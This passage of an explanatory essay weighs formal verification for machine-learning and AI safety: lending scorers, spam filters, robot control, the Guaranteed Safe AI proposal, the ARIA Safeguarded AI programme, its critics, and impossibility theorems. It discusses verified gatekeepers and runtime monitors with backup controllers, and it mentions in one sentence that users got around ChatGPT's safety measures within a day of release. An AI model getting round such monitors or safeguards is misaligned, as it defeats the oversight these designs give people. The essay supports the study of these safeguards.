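US lenders must also explain the principal reasons for a refusal specifically and accurately, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), and monotonicity does not satisfy this duty. Suppose a scorer returns the lower of two ratings out of 100, one for income and one for payment history, and the lender approves scores of 60 or more. An applicant with 40 on both is refused. The scorer is monotone in both ratings, but raising either one alone to 100 leaves her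 score at 40. A method that changes one input at a time would therefore find no reason for the refusal. Provenir also warns that constraints are not enough to explain a refusal when inputs interact.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that the CFPB emphasized testing for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. Disparate impact depends on who applies, so a proof over all possible applicants cannot rule it out.

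Spam and malware detectors also have named inputs, and the rule lists that Chen and colleagues trained were small enough to verify. Experts can say in advance which inputs cost an attacker money to change. But they have no formula for spam, so they cannot prove that every spam account scores above the threshold. They also lack a model of how attackers will adapt. For example, the rule that extra followers never make an account look more like spam relies on followers costing money. If followers became almost free, the proof would still be correct, but attackers could use them to lower their spam scores.

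Control of a known machine can meet every condition. Sensors measure position and speed, engineers know the equations of motion, and the controller can be small. Engineers can also state properties over time in the languages described in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. An engineer can use it to require an office robot to keep returning to two offices and never enter the conference room while it is busy. Signal temporal logic applies to measured quantities and also gives the margin by which a requirement is met or missed. If a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from a wall for ten seconds and its closest approach is 2.3 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres.

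For a machine, the condition most likely to fail is having an accurate model of the environment. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that methods for proving safety during learning either need such a model or do not scale to large domains. A robot arm in a cage is therefore a much easier case than the same arm next to people, who are hard to model.

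Judging whether an open-ended written answer is helpful meets none of the conditions, since no input variable represents helpfulness and solvers cannot handle a full-sized reward model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid this, but extracting beliefs from a black-box model is also difficult. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

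| Task | Named, measured inputs | Property stated in advance | Provable model | Environment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending score | Yes, if the data are correct | Yes for the direction of an effect, no for a fair outcome | Yes | Missing for claims about repayment |
| Spam or malware score | Yes, but attackers choose many of the values | Yes for the cost of evasion, no for what counts as spam | Yes | Missing, because attackers adapt |
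| Control of a known machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the controller is small | Yes, within the conditions that engineers modelled |
| Helpfulness of a written answer | No | No | Not at full size | No |

### Narrowing a task to regain a proof

When a proof fails, the designer can restrict the range in which the system operates. The loan scorer is not monotone in debt, but the fault appears only when debt exceeds income by more than 20. If the lender excludes those applicants, the property holds for the rest. The excluded region is 9% of all combinations of income and debt, and a person has to assess the applicants in it. A restriction can exclude much more than this. Bak and Tran's safety proof for the aircraft networks covered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, so it does not apply to slower drones.

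Alternatively, the system can fall back on a safe default outside the proved range. The lender could automatically refuse everyone in the excluded region. This changes no decisions if the threshold is 60, because nobody there scores above 43, but with a threshold of 40 it would turn away some people whom the scorer would have approved. Many tasks also have no harmless default. An aeroplane in flight, for example, cannot stop the way a car can at the side of the road.

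Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, describes a version for machines that, like the satellite example, combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify the behaviour of the combination, so the main controller can be a large network that nobody has verified. The monitor works only if it can observe whether the proof's assumptions hold. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend looking for assumptions that are enough for the proof and easy to check during operation, even if weaker ones would also be enough.

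Stronger protection against a wrong assumption reduces performance. If the designer in the braking example assumes that the car can brake only half as hard, to allow for ice, the proof also covers icy roads. But the car must then start braking twice as far from the wall, even on dry roads.

A designer can also leave the scorer unproved and verify a filter that blocks some answers regardless of their score. For example, a program can block every answer that contains a string from a fixed list. The proof covers the filter but not the reward model's scores for helpfulness.

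Filters also reject good options. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a filter on changes a system makes to its own parameters. Suppose the system's behaviour is 3 units away from anything unsafe, and changing the parameters by one unit moves the behaviour by at most 2 (the Lipschitz constant). Any change smaller than 1.5 is then safe, and the filter rejects all others, including harmless ones. In a test on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters, such a filter accepted only 35.2% of the safe changes. The guarantee that it accepted no unsafe ones depended on estimated Lipschitz constants. Scrivens obtained a guarantee that didn't depend on these estimates only for up to 17,408 parameters.

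For some systems, the designer can specify how the whole system should behave without specifying the learned part. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car with a network that recognises people. Nobody can write down what counts as a picture of a person, but "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state. The hard part is then building the environment model, which has to describe the sensors and everything the car might meet.

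### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to general AI systems. In their proposal, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result can be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

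They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance when an adversary is looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade.

The world may be too complicated to model accurately, but proponents of this approach argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A verifier can also take the model's uncertainty into account. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for 100 steps then has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance falls to about 37%. Long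 tasks therefore need a very accurate model.

People are especially hard to predict. The proposal is to model a person as a set of possible behaviours and require safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict which one will occur, but it can make the system useless. If any pedestrian might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has to stay below about 7 metres per second on every street with a pavement. Seshia and colleagues had warned in 2017 that models which allow too many behaviours produce too many false alarms. (Sanjit Seshia is an author of both papers.)

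The specification could range from a few hand-written rules to a complete account of what people want. An intermediate option is a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person" or "injury". As with specification networks, the proof is then only as reliable as the networks.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a related programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of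 the necessary skills anyway.

In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of *Safeguarded AI* funding for physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the programme's priority. It moved £18 million from the cancelled work into tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. The programme's page now lists Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor. In her plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme is due to end in 2027.

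Software fits the four conditions better than the physical world does. A program's inputs are exact, and engineers can define many of its security properties. In an earlier US programme, HACMS, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices as later goals. Her stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not a failure of proofs about physical systems. However, the programme has not shown that such proofs work for general AI.

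### The critics' case

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, while the serious dangers are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs covered the code, not the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

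Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One of Dickson's examples is a proof that a given DNA sequence is harmless, which would require modeling the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed measurements of a body as its starting point. For a chatbot that must not spread misinformation, it is unclear what to model, because the reader could post an answer anywhere.

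A reply published with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that Dickson attacks a more extreme proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, because proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse certain known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. That is a fair answer for a fixed list of sequences, which a small program can check. But the list does not cover new pathogens, and proving that a new sequence is harmless raises Dickson's problem of simulating the body again.

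Dickson also treats the proposal as a promise of zero failures, although Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow limits on the probability of failure. Such a limit still requires a defensible estimate of the world model's error, which is hard to get for events that have never happened.

Supporters point to AI itself as a reason for optimism. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, described extracting an algorithm for addition from a neural network, rewriting it in Python and using the verification language Dafny to prove it correct for all numbers. He presented this as a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, so the example shows how AI could reduce the work of finding proofs but does not address the shortage of specifications. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as one method among several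 but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim.

### Do impossibility theorems rule out small proofs?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 claim that no verifier can do everything AI safety requires, but neither rules out a proof about a fixed, small scorer.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues that a verifier cannot be sound, complete and fast at once. Part of the argument is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. But this result concerns how running time grows across all ReLU networks, and a particular network may still be easy to verify. For example, verifying a one-input property of the loan scorer requires checking at most four cases.

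For systems that can run any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide such properties for every program. Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite precision. It does not apply to a small ReLU scorer either.

The paper also claims that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs and therefore misses failures elsewhere. Its example is a classifier that takes x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when x is above θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart.

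A verifier that reads the model's parameters can compare θ with 0.05. A tester who sees only outputs could try x = 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The proof of the general claim assumes that the verifier only runs the model on chosen inputs. The claim therefore does not cover solvers such as Reluplex, which use the weights to analyze infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal concedes that such solvers are sound and complete on bounded problems, but can take exponential time in the worst case.

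Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different argument, based on the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string (the string's Kolmogorov complexity). Let x be a record of one input to an AI system, its output and the policy it should follow. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no fixed sound proof system can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity above n".

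Suppose a proof system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through all proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for this n, and print its x. If the program needs 10,000 bits for the proof system and about 20 more to write down n, it outputs x in roughly 10,020 bits. So the complexity of x is at most about 10,020, which contradicts the proved statement that it is above 1,000,000.

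Hasan's conclusion that a fixed verifier cannot certify all compliant records of high complexity does not follow, because the contradiction comes entirely from the claim about complexity, and a verifier only has to prove that a record x complies. Suppose the policy is "the commanded speed is below 30", and x contains a million random bits from a camera and a commanded speed of 20. A program can read the speed and confirm compliance without proving anything about the complexity of the camera data. The same is true of any policy that a program can check, including a limit on a small scorer's output. Hasan's suggested remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each record, also requires a fixed checker that can accept such proofs.

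*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a limit that matters more for claims about outcomes. In one fixed, finite environment, an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe across all finite environments. For example, an engineer can in principle determine whether a car is safe on a model of one test track, though the computation may take too long, but no general procedure can determine for every system whether it is safe on every possible track.
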